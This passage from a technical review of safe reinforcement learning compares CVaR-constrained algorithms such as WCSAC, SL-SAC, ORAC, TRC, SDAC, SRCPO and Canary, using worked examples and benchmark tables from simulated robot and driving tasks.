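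Keeping only one distribution for each state and action also limits the method. This does no harm in the earlier two-step example, because no choices remain after the second step. The distributions there do not depend on the threshold, so tracking s is enough for the agent to gamble after 8 and take the sure cost after 0. When more choices remain, the future cost of an action depends on how the agent will respond to different thresholds, and one distribution cannot describe all the cases. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) therefore describes the method as covering the special setting where the best policy does not need an augmented state.

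Tracking still did better than the simple rule in experiments. Lim and Malik trained policies to decide when to exercise stock options, using simulated prices fitted to ten large US stocks from 2005 to 2015. On real prices from 2016 to 2019, their method had a better CVaR across the tail fractions tested, especially the small ones. In the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and three training runs, their method's returns were more concentrated and its CVaR was better overall, while the simple rule had a worse average return and CVaR than ordinary training. These runs were short, and Lim and Malik caution that longer training could change the outcome. A later agent by Ávila Pires and colleagues removes the restriction to one distribution by giving the network the threshold as an input.

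## How do worst-case actor-critic methods use the tail estimate?

An actor-critic method can include a distributional critic's CVaR estimate in the actor's loss to steer the policy away from actions with poor worst-case outcomes. It can also use the estimate to update the Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets how heavily those outcomes count against reward. WCSAC (Yang et al., 2021) uses the estimate in both ways.

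### One update of WCSAC

WCSAC extends Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which gives the policy a bonus for entropy, the randomness of its actions, so that it keeps exploring. For each update, WCSAC draws a batch of transitions from the replay buffer and adjusts the networks one after another.

The two reward critics come first. After a transition with reward r, both move towards

$$r+\gamma\big[\min(Q_1(x',a'),\,Q_2(x',a'))-\eta\log\pi(a'\mid x')\big],$$

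where the current policy chooses a′, and η is the weight on entropy, often called the temperature. Using the lower of the two predictions counteracts a tendency of learned values to be too high.

The cost critic treats the cost-to-go as Gaussian, so it needs only two networks, one for the mean μ and one for the variance σ². When the state and action determine the step's cost c, the recursions are

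$$\mu(x,a)=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\mu(x',a')],$$

$$\sigma^2(x,a)=\gamma^2\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(x',a')]+\mathrm{Var}[\mu(x',a')]\big).$$

Yang and colleagues write the second equation in a longer form that reduces to this one. The variance comes from the uncertainty that remains after the next step and from the differences between possible next states. Suppose the next state is harmless with probability 0.9 and otherwise always leads to a cost of 100. Ignoring discounting, the mean is 10 and the variance is 900.

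A single observed transition gives only a noisy target for the variance:

$$(c+\gamma\mu')^2-\mu^2+\gamma^2\sigma'^2.$$

In the example, the variance target is −100 or 9,900, which averages to the correct 900. But the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and target standard deviations, so the network learns the average standard deviation instead of the average variance. If training replaces negative targets with zero, σ settles near 10 instead of 30. The tail estimate can therefore be too low, apart from the error caused by assuming a Gaussian shape.

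From the mean and standard deviation, the critic computes CVaR in closed form:

$$\Gamma(x,a)=\mu(x,a)+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma(x,a).$$

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its quantile function. The multiple of σ is 0.195 at α = 0.9, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. (Some later papers misprint Φ⁻¹ as Φ, which would make the last one 3.45.)

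The actor then chooses new actions for the states in the batch and reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\log\pi(a\mid x)-Q(x,a)+\lambda\,\Gamma(x,a)\big],$$

where Q is the lower of the two reward predictions. Only the last term differs from SAC. With μ in place of Γ, this would be the loss of SAC-Lagrangian, which is also what WCSAC becomes at α = 1.

The algorithm adjusts both weights automatically. The temperature η rises when the policy's entropy is below a chosen minimum and falls when it is above. The multiplier λ rises when the average of Γ over the batch exceeds the discounted cost limit, and otherwise falls. For a cost limit of 15 per 1,000-step episode and γ = 0.99, the discounted limit is 1.5. If the critic predicts a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere, Γ is 1.10 at α = 0.9, 1.40 at α = 0.5 and 1.88 at α = 0.1, so λ rises only at α = 0.1. In the journal version, Yang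 and colleagues recommend a faster learning rate for λ than for the other parts, because a multiplier that adapts slowly does not make the policy safe in time.

### The first tests

The 2021 experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks. In the simpler of two environments, the goal and a single hazard were fixed, and the robot started at a random position. Each step inside the hazard added a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 15. Yang and colleagues trained each method three times and ran each final policy for 100 episodes.

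| Method | Average cost | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on average cost, but the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 142. These 30 of the 300 episodes account for practically all of its cost. Ordinary training thus produced almost the same pattern as policy A, the invented example from the start.

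Each version of WCSAC met the limit at its own α, but only the one with α = 0.1 kept the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within 15. The margin was thin, since the 30 worst episodes had a total cost of about 429 and 22 more steps in the hazard across them would have broken the limit. That policy also had the lowest return of any trained policy in the test.

The difference in average cost between α = 0.9 (4.2) and SAC-Lagrangian (14.3) is harder to explain, because their objectives differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Part of the difference may be chance, since each had only three training runs.

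### Replacing the Gaussian

Most episodes in that test had no cost and a few had a high cost, a distribution that no Gaussian can represent. In the journal version, Yang and colleagues point out that a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance can still underestimate the tail. They therefore add a second cost critic, an implicit quantile network, and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

The Gaussian and quantile critics were first compared in a toy game where a spy gathers information over up to 100 missions and leaves traces, which are the cost. Bolder missions yield more information but leave more traces. In one variant, every spy completes all the missions, so the total cost is roughly Gaussian, and both critics kept CVaR within the limit. In the other, a spy who has gathered too little after five missions must retire, so the distribution of total cost has two peaks, one for early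 retirements and one for full careers. There, the Gaussian critic met the limit only when α was about 0.7 or more. The quantile critic met it at every α tested, though it was more cautious than necessary at small α.

The harder tests used two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25. In PointGoal, a simple robot must reach a goal among several hazards. In CarButton, a car-like robot must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained each version ten times and evaluated it over 1,000 episodes.

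| Critic | PointGoal: return | Average cost | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CarButton: return | Average cost | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

The quantile critic met its limit in every case, while the Gaussian critic never did. The shape of the Gaussian cannot fully explain this, because the Gaussian version also exceeded its limit at α = 1, by more than 60% in PointGoal and by 160% in CarButton. At α = 1, the formula uses only the mean, so the shape of the tail has no effect, and the Gaussian critic's estimate of the mean must have been wrong too. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and reduces overfitting,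 but they did not test this.

The safety limit also greatly reduced task performance. SAC with no limit had returns of 28.9 and 21.4 on the two tasks. At α = 0.5, the quantile version kept about a third of that return in PointGoal and almost none in CarButton. In PointGoal, the average cost of its worst half of episodes was only 9% higher than the average over all episodes. Because cost varied so little between episodes, the test was not much harder than one with a limit on average cost.

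### When the multiplier follows the critic

During training on both of the harder tasks, the Gaussian version's λ quickly settled at a small value while the measured cost stayed well above the limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the critic's estimate was below the limit, so the algorithm treated an unsafe policy as safe and stopped improving it.

This failure is hard to escape because the actor and the multiplier are both updated with the same estimate. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why that estimate tends to be too low. The actor is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so it favours those whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 30, and the critic's error for each is independently +10 or −10 with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 20 three times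 out of four, and 25 on average. With a limit of 27, λ would usually fall although both actions break the limit. The critic then uses such predictions as targets for earlier states, which spreads the error to those states.

Wu and colleagues add that reward critics tolerate errors better than cost critics. Overestimating every reward by the same amount doesn't change which action is best. But the predicted cost is compared with a fixed limit, so even a small error can move λ in the wrong direction. They confirmed the bias in SAC-Lagrangian by comparing its cost predictions during training with the discounted cost of 100 test episodes. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated cost as the primary reason that constrained methods break their limits during training.

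The remedy of Wu and colleagues keeps λ tied to the critic but makes the estimate pessimistic. They train several cost critics from different starting weights and use the mean of their predictions plus a multiple of the standard deviation between them. They also replace λ in the actor's loss with

$$\max\{0,\;\lambda-k\,(d-\hat C)\},$$

where Ĉ is the pessimistic estimate and k is a positive constant. The penalty therefore reacts at once when the estimate crosses the limit, without waiting for λ to catch up. In their tests, this reduced the oscillation of reward and cost during training.

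### Using measured costs for the multiplier

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, make a different change, updating λ from recent episode costs instead of from the critic. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, still trains the actor on a quantile critic's CVaR estimate, as WCSAC does. It averages the worst fraction α of the recent episode costs and raises λ when this measured CVaR exceeds the limit d. The costs are undiscounted, so the limit needs no conversion.

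Updating λ from the measured cost corrects some of the critic's errors. If the critic estimates the CVaR of every action at half its true value, the measured cost stays too high and λ keeps rising. Once λ has doubled, the actor's loss is the same as with a correct critic and the original λ.

The other new part of SL-SAC is how it trains its reward critics. It uses three pairs of them and adds random noise to their parameter updates, a technique called Langevin dynamics. The noise keeps the critics different from each other and helps them avoid solutions that generalise poorly. Keswani and colleagues tried the same noise on the cost critic, but it made training less stable, so they left it out.

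SL-SAC kept its average cost within the limit of 25 on all ten tasks tested from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor of Safety Gym. Its average cost was the lowest, or tied for lowest, on seven of them. The tests used α = 0.5 and five training runs per task. In a walking task with a speed limit, SL-SAC's average cost was 5.1, compared with 29.1 for the quantile version of WCSAC, and its return was also higher.

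The benchmark tables contain only average costs, although the method limits CVaR. For α = 0.5, the averages still give an upper bound, because CVaR can be at most twice the average. On seven tasks the average was 10.1 or less, so CVaR over all test episodes combined must have been at most 25. On the other three, with averages of 12.5, 16.9 and 19.2, it could have exceeded 25. Even with an average of 10.1, the worst tenth of episodes could average 101, so the tables cannot be used to answer Tetteh and Fleming's question about the worst 10% of episodes.

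The results do not isolate the effect of the new multiplier either. The ablations vary the reward critics, the optimisers and α, but none changes only the signal for λ. In three of the four navigation tasks, WCSAC had both a lower average cost and a lower return than SL-SAC. In PointGoal, for instance, its cost was 3.2 compared with 16.9, and its return was 5.5 compared with 11.0. There, letting λ follow the critic was associated with too much caution rather than too little.

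Keswani and colleagues also prove that, for any set of costs, the measured CVaR pushes λ at least as high as the measured average would. This result compares two measured signals, so it does not show that a measured CVaR is better than the critic's.

In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, the limit was 0.1 collisions or similar events per episode. SL-SAC settled at a lower average than the other methods, but every method stayed above the limit.

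### What measured costs cannot fix

A correct λ doesn't help if the critic ranks actions wrongly, because the actor's updates still depend on the critic. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an extreme case in a SAC-Lagrangian baseline that adjusted λ from measured episode costs. The actor kept shifting toward actions with lower predicted costs, and the critic's predictions fell to about −800, although the true values had to lie between 0 and 100. The return collapsed. Forcing the predictions to be at least zero prevented this.

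Measured costs are also scarce. Policy A, for example, has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1 because one episode in ten costs 100. With a list of 20 episodes, the estimate is the average of the two highest costs. It is 0 when the list contains no bad episode (12% of the time) and 50 when it contains exactly one (27% of the time). The average estimate is about 74, so a short list tends to underestimate the CVaR, and λ sometimes falls when it should rise. A longer list reduces the error but includes more episodes from outdated policies.

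The list could be as short as one episode. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts λ this way after each episode of a deployed policy, without retraining, to limit the average cost. One episode's cost is a noisy but unbiased estimate of that average. The method doesn't work for CVaR, because the CVaR of one episode is just its cost, so over many updates λ would respond to the average. The Rockafellar–Uryasev expression with a fixed ν avoids this problem, and Chow and colleagues' episode-based algorithm uses it to update λ.

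Delayed feedback can also make λ oscillate. SL-SAC adjusts λ at every time step, but a new cost arrives only when an episode ends. In a 1,000-step episode, the same list of costs pushes λ in the same direction 1,000 times. If the learning rate is too high, λ overshoots, the policy becomes too cautious, and λ then falls too far. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats this as a control theory problem and reduces the oscillation with a controller that regulates the current cost, estimates the disturbances acting on it and compensates for them.

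The critic's estimate is available at every step and draws on all stored transitions, but it may be systematically wrong. The alternative is to measure actual outcomes, which is slower and noisier.

### When caution prevents learning

Critics can also overestimate cost. If a critic wrongly rates a safe route as dangerous, the policy may avoid it and never collect the data that would correct the error. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues found this problem in WCSAC and proposed ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic) as a remedy in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

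One example is a maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always costs 4. The short one costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens with probability 0.15. The short route's average cost is 4.7, which meets a limit of 5 on the average, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20, so only the long route meets the same limit on CVaR. In ten training runs, SAC-Lagrangian always learned the short route, WCSAC learned the long route six times and neither route in the other four, and ORAC learned the long route every time. When the guard's probability was 0.1, WCSAC learned the long route only three times and ORAC eight times.

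ORAC changes only how the agent collects data. It trains several cost critics and two reward critics, and treats disagreement between them as a sign that an action needs exploring. For reward, it adds a multiple of the disagreement to the average prediction. For cost, it subtracts a multiple from each quantile before computing CVaR. It then shifts the agent's action in the direction that improves

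$$\hat Q(x,a)-\bar\lambda\,\hat\Gamma(x,a),$$

where the hats mark the optimistic estimates. The weight λ̄ is λ minus the room left under the limit, d − Γ̂, and never less than zero, so reward counts for more where the predicted tail is well within the limit. A bound on the distance from the current policy keeps the shift small, and it shrinks to zero by the end of training.

λ itself follows the critic exactly as in WCSAC. Measured costs would suit ORAC less well, because they would come from the exploring policy, which takes more risks than the policy the agent is going to use.

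The next table gives the CVaR that McCarthy and colleagues measured after training, at the α used in training. PointButton is like CarButton but uses the simpler robot. In CityLearn, the agent tries to keep a building near a target temperature despite random power cuts.

| Task and limit | α | WCSAC: CVaR | ORAC: CVaR | WCSAC: return | ORAC: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 10 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
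| PointGoal, 10 | 0.25 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| PointButton, 10 | 0.5 | 11.9 | 9.6 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| PointButton, 10 | 0.25 | 11.4 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| CityLearn, 720 | 0.05 | 699.7 | 702.8 | −1,417.6 | −1,299.3 |

ORAC met the limit in four cases and WCSAC in two, but the differences in CVaR are smaller than the variation between training runs. ORAC's success in PointButton at α = 0.5 also depended on its settings. McCarthy and colleagues tried two other degrees of optimism for cost and two for reward, and all four gave CVaRs above the limit, ranging from 10.3 to 14.3.

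The WCSAC results in the table come from a modified version that learns a threshold and uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression instead of averaging the top quantiles. The original quantile version did much worse. At α = 0.5, its CVaR was 14.3 in PointGoal and 25.8 in PointButton, compared with 9.0 and 13.0 for the modified version in the same five-run comparison. These results contradict the impression from Yang and colleagues' own tests that the quantile critic reliably meets its limit. However, the modified version never found the right route in the maze.

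Optimism also makes training more dangerous. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tested ORAC's exploration in three simulated traffic scenarios with a cost limit close to zero. It led to between 3,215 and 3,837 collisions and off-road events per scenario during training, compared with between 1,123 and 1,794 for their own method, COX-Q. COX-Q shortens the exploratory shift when the predicted average cost would exceed the limit. In unsafe situations, it also avoids shifts that improve reward but raise cost, or that lower cost but reduce reward.

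Optimistic exploration did not reliably prevent overly cautious policies either. In the overtaking scenario, the policy trained with ORAC's exploration ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 test episodes, while the COX-Q policy never did. The two had almost the same number of collisions (97 and 99). These results come from one training run per method. In navigation tasks, where costs are rare, Li and colleagues used ten runs and found little difference between the two kinds of exploration. They concluded that the main obstacle there was that the critic underestimated cost.

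## What do trust-region methods add, and can they combine both routes?

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the cost estimate exceeds the limit, and it can then overshoot. In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2023) blame this for WCSAC's low scores on several robot tasks, where heavy constraint violations early in training led to overly cautious policies.

Trust-region methods restrict each policy update. They predict a candidate policy's cost from data that the current policy has collected, and reject candidates whose predicted cost is over the limit. They consider only candidates close to the current policy, because the prediction is unreliable for policies further away.

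### Predicting the next policy's cost

Most of these methods build on constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017 for limits on the average cost. CPO uses the cost advantage A(x, a), the amount by which taking action a in state x raises the expected cost-to-go above the current policy's average there. If J(π) is the current policy's average discounted cost, the predicted cost of a candidate π′ is

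$$L(\pi')=J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A(x,a)\big].$$

The states come from the current policy and the actions from the candidate, so the prediction ignores the fact that different actions lead to different states. The trust region limits this error. It caps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, at a small number δ. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the resulting guarantee as

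$$J(\pi')\le L(\pi')+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_x\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A(x,a)]\Big|.$$

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the fraction is about 1,400. Even if the candidate's choices change the expected cost-to-go by at most 0.01 in every state, the true cost could exceed the prediction by 14, compared with a discounted limit of 2.5 in the earlier example. The guarantee shows why smaller steps are safer, but at ordinary step sizes it is too loose to ensure that the next policy meets the limit. It also assumes exact advantages, which a neural critic can only estimate.

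### CVaR from the mean and the variance

CVaR is not an average, so CPO's prediction does not apply to it directly. Kim and Oh's algorithm, TRC, applies WCSAC's Gaussian formula to the discounted episode cost. The mean and standard deviation in that formula depend on only two averages, the mean cost and the mean squared cost. If C′ is the cost-to-go after a step with cost c, then

$$(c+\gamma C')^2=c^2+2\gamma\,c\,C'+\gamma^2C'^2,$$

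so a critic can learn the expected square step by step, much as it learns the mean. Kim and Oh derive a prediction for each average, L₁ for the mean and L₂ for the mean square, and prove that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi')\le L_1+k_\alpha\sqrt{L_2-L_1^2}+\text{a term that grows with the distance between the policies.}$$

Here k is the Gaussian multiple, 1.75 at α = 0.1. The proof assumes Gaussian costs and finitely many states. The practical algorithm drops the last term, because keeping it would make the steps very small, and replaces the rest with a linear approximation. The neural-network version therefore constrains a predicted CVaR rather than the proven upper bound.

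TRC computes the mean and variance over all episodes together, so it includes differences between starting states and avoids the earlier mistake of averaging the states' CVaRs. In the earlier example with two starting states, its formula gives 90, while averaging gives 50 and the correct value is 100. But the Gaussian assumption can still underestimate a bad tail. Policy A has a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest, so its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 30. At α = 0.1, the formula gives a CVaR of 63 instead of 100.

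Kim and Oh trained three simulated robots to reach goals among hazards, with α = 0.125 and a limit of 0.025 per step, or 25 in a 1,000-step episode. TRC's violations had a CVaR of 0.016 to 0.019 per step, although Kim and Oh computed these values with the same Gaussian formula. TRC had the highest score on all three tasks, with the score defined as the reward divided by one plus the number of violations. On a real wheeled robot, TRC's policy completed ten runs without hitting an obstacle. CPO's policy hit an obstacle in four of its ten runs, and WCSAC's hit none but had a negative reward. Ten runs are few, since a policy that collides in a quarter of its runs would still have a 6% chance of completing ten without a collision.

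TRC needs fresh data for each update. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) introduces a version that reuses data from earlier policies, so it can learn from fewer samples. Because those policies visited different states, it adjusts its predictions to account for the policy that collected the data, and adapts the trust region to keep the next policy close to that data. It met its limits early in training and earned high returns, but it still uses the Gaussian formula.

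### When no nearby policy is safe

If the current policy is far over the limit, there may be no safe policy inside the trust region. TRC then drops the reward objective and only reduces the predicted CVaR. This is harder with several limits, because an update that corrects one violation may worsen another.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, handle all the limits together. When no nearby policy is safe, their algorithm, SDAC (safe distributional actor-critic), looks for the smallest parameter change g that satisfies, for every limit k,

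$$g_k^{\top}g+c_k\le 0.$$

Here g_k is the gradient of the kth constrained quantity, and c_k is the amount by which that quantity exceeds its limit, plus a safety margin. SDAC caps c_k at the largest reduction one step could achieve, so that a badly exceeded limit does not dominate the others. If the solution lies outside the trust region, the algorithm shortens the step.

Kim and colleagues prove that this procedure meets every limit after finitely many steps. They assume that the constrained quantities are smooth, convex functions of the policy's parameters, that some policy stays strictly within every limit, and that the trust region is small enough.

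Convexity is unrealistic for neural networks, and it fails even in the earlier one-step problem. There, a policy takes the risky action, which earns 10 and costs 100, with probability p. SDAC uses the same formula as TRC, which at α = 0.1 gives

$$100p+175\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This expression rises until p is about 0.75 and then falls, because a policy that almost always takes the risky action has a predictable cost. If training starts above that point, each step that reduces the expression makes the risky action more likely. The policy ends up always taking it, so its CVaR is 100, above the limit of 25.

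SDAC has a quantile critic, but it uses the quantiles only to compute a mean and a standard deviation and discards their information about the shape of the tail. The critic learns from a weighted mix of targets that use one, two or more observed costs before relying on the critic's own prediction. This reduces bias but adds noise. In walking tasks with several limits, SDAC satisfied all the limits in about half as many steps as the next-best method. In Safety Gym, it had about 44% fewer violations than the next-best method.

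### Bounding the overshoot instead

Accumulated cost offers a way to bound CVaR without assuming a shape. For a fixed ν, the expected overshoot is an ordinary average once the state includes the remaining threshold, so CPO's prediction applies to it. Let L_ν(π′) be the predicted overshoot of the candidate and e the largest error the trust region allows. Any ν in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives at least the true CVaR, so

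$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi')\le\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(L_\nu(\pi')+e\big).$$

In the earlier two-step example with α = 0.5 and ν = 8, a first cost of 8 leaves a threshold of 0. The gamble then overshoots by 2 on average and the sure cost by 4. If the policy chooses each option half the time, its average overshoot is 3, so the advantage is −1 for the gamble and +1 for the sure cost. Raising the probability of the gamble to 0.6 lowers the expected overshoot by 0.2 in this state and by 0.1 over all episodes, since half of the episodes reach this state. The bound on CVaR therefore falls by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A distributional critic can supply these advantages from its quantiles, as in Lim and Malik's method.

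*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) combines the two routes in an algorithm called CVaR-CPO. The paper uses a bound on the CVaR-related difference between two policies to restate the problem with an augmented state and a trust region. The algorithm then updates the policy with the Lagrangian method and estimates the CVaR value function from quantiles of the cost distribution. On constrained control tasks, the trained policies satisfied the safety constraints and performed about as well as most other safe methods.

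The two routes can be combined, but Kim, Cho and colleagues point out in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* that CVaR-CPO, like the algorithm of Chow and colleagues, guarantees convergence only to a local optimum.

### Searching over thresholds

Kim and colleagues' own algorithm, SRCPO (spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization), is designed to find the global optimum. Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of quantiles in which worse outcomes get at least as much weight as better ones. CVaR is the special case that weights the worst fraction α of outcomes equally and gives the rest no weight.

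SRCPO's inner level trains a policy for each threshold, using a state that includes the accumulated cost. Its outer level keeps a probability distribution over thresholds and shifts it towards those whose policies earn the most reward after a penalty for exceeding the limit.

In the one-step problem, the average reward the inner level can achieve depends on the ν chosen by the outer search. At ν = 0, the inner level finds the best permitted policy, p = 0.025, with an average reward of 0.25. At ν = 20, the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is 20 + 800p, which limits p to 0.00625 and the average reward to 0.0625. The outer level therefore moves towards ν = 0, though a local search can miss this value.

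The proof covers problems with finitely many augmented states, actions and thresholds, and a table with a separate parameter for each state-action pair. It also assumes that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that, at the inner level, some policy stays strictly below the limit. No such policy exists for a threshold above d, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression then exceeds d for every policy. The outer penalty should steer the search away from those thresholds, but the inner theorem does not cover them.

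The neural-network version keeps the two levels but not the guarantee. One policy network takes the threshold as an input, the outer distribution is a truncated Gaussian, and a quantile critic estimates the overshoot. To compare fairly with other methods, Kim and colleagues removed the accumulated cost from the policy and critic inputs of both SRCPO and CVaR-CPO, so they did not test the full combination of augmented state, trust region and distributional critic.

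With a tail fraction of 0.25 and five training runs per task, SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods that kept average cost per step below the threshold. The quantile version of WCSAC earned more in the Safety Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the threshold. Kim and colleagues think this happened because WCSAC averages the risks of individual states, which understates the tail. They also compared risk measures at settings with similar average costs. CVaR left the widest gap between the median and the 99th percentile over 500 test episodes, because it gives the most extreme costs no extra weight.

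### Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess return to the mean and variance but drop the Gaussian assumption. Their algorithm, Canary, limits VaR by keeping P(C > d) at or below α. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound on this probability for any distribution with mean μ (below d) and standard deviation σ:

$$P(C>d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

Requiring the right side to be at most α is the same as requiring

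$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}-1}\le d.$$

The left side is also the highest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have, so a policy that meets the condition also meets a CVaR limit. For policy A, the formula gives 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, which is exactly the policy's CVaR.

For most other distributions, the condition is much stricter than necessary. The table shows how often a policy in the one-step problem may take the risky action under each kind of limit, with d = 25 and α = 0.1.

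| Limit | Highest p | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (VaR) | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| True CVaR | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| CVaR by the Gaussian formula | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Cantelli | 0.0066 | 0.066 |

Canary would allow violations in 0.66% of episodes although the limit permits 10%, and it would give up 93% of the available reward.

The same formula can be used to check TRC. At α = 0.125, the Cantelli multiple of σ is 2.65, compared with 1.65 for a Gaussian. With the Cantelli multiple, Kim and Oh's simulation results give CVaRs of at most about 0.025 to 0.028 per step, whatever the true distribution. TRC's CVaRs were therefore close to or below the limit of 0.025 even in the worst case.

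Canary uses the accumulated cost to split the squared episode cost into per-step increases. If the accumulated cost is y and the next step costs c, the square grows by c² + 2yc. For instance, if y is 10 and c is 1, it grows by 1 + 20 = 21. Since this increase depends on y, Canary adds y to the state, whereas TRC uses the cost still to come.

When no safe update is available, Canary first reduces the average cost if it is above d, and only then reduces the Cantelli expression. This order avoids the trap in the one-step problem, where the first stage lowers p to 0.25 from any starting point and the second stage lowers it further.

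Tangri and Calliess bound how much one update can violate the Cantelli constraint, assuming bounded costs and exact estimates of advantages and moments. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)² from CPO, where γ is the cost discount. Their experiments use undiscounted costs (γ = 1), which makes the bound infinite but lets Canary constrain the actual episode cost without converting the limit.

They also argue that Canary learns more from each batch. At α = 0.02, a CVaR estimate from 1,000 episodes uses only the worst 20, while the mean and variance use every episode with a nonzero cost. They prove that the relative noise in Canary's estimates stays bounded as α shrinks if costs are common and several regularity conditions hold. The advantage disappears when few episodes have any cost. A rare high cost can also dominate the variance. In policy B, the one episode in 100 with a cost of 100 accounts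 for 92% of the mean square, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a batch includes such an episode.

### A comparison at a 2% tail

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary against CVaR-CPO, CPO and CPPO (CVaR proximal policy optimization). CPPO is a common baseline for limiting cost, but the original algorithm, from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022), constrains the return. In the pseudocode, the algorithm sums each sampled episode's rewards and penalises the average shortfall below a learned threshold. The tolerance also changes during training with the current episodes' returns, so there is no fixed limit.

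In *CVaR Safe RL*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues present CPPO as protection against disturbances in the agent's observations and the environment's transitions, and link both to the range of the policy's value function. They use Lagrangian relaxation, so CPPO lacks CPO's trust-region constraint. Tangri and Calliess's version applies the CVaR limit to cost.

The tests used α = 0.02 and 30 training runs per method. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with an energy budget, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. A run counts as safe if at most 2% of its episodes in the second half of training exceeded the limit.

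| Method | EcoAnt: safe runs | Reward | PointGoal: safe runs | Reward | IcyLake: safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100% | 81 | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 0% | 123 | 87% | 6.4 | 53% | 0.93 |
| CPPO | 3% | 48 | 47% | 7.3 | 0% | 1.0 |
| CPO, limiting the share of violations | 0% | 203 | 0% | 12.1 | 7% | 0.96 |
| PPO, no limit | 0% | 1,321 | 0% | 69.0 | 0% | 1.0 |

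The test measures VaR, a looser requirement than CVaR-CPO's own limit. CVaR-CPO therefore broke that limit in all 30 EcoAnt runs, with an average violation rate of 3.8%. CVaR-CPO's settings may not have been the best for these tasks, because only CPPO's came from a search. Even so, CPPO's violation rate in IcyLake stayed between 32% and 37% across all 12 settings searched.

Canary was the safest method overall, but it usually earned the least reward, and in two of the three tasks it did not satisfy its own Cantelli constraint. At α = 0.02, that constraint requires the limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. The median distance was 6.1 standard deviations in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, and every run in those tasks broke the constraint. On average, only 0.2% and 1.1% of episodes exceeded the limit, because Cantelli's inequality is loose.

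The same measurements are evidence against the Gaussian assumption in TRC and SDAC. In EcoAnt, the limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. A Gaussian cost would exceed that limit about once in two billion episodes, but the measured cost exceeded it about once in 500.

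## Why can learned tail estimates miss rare costs, and what reduces the error?

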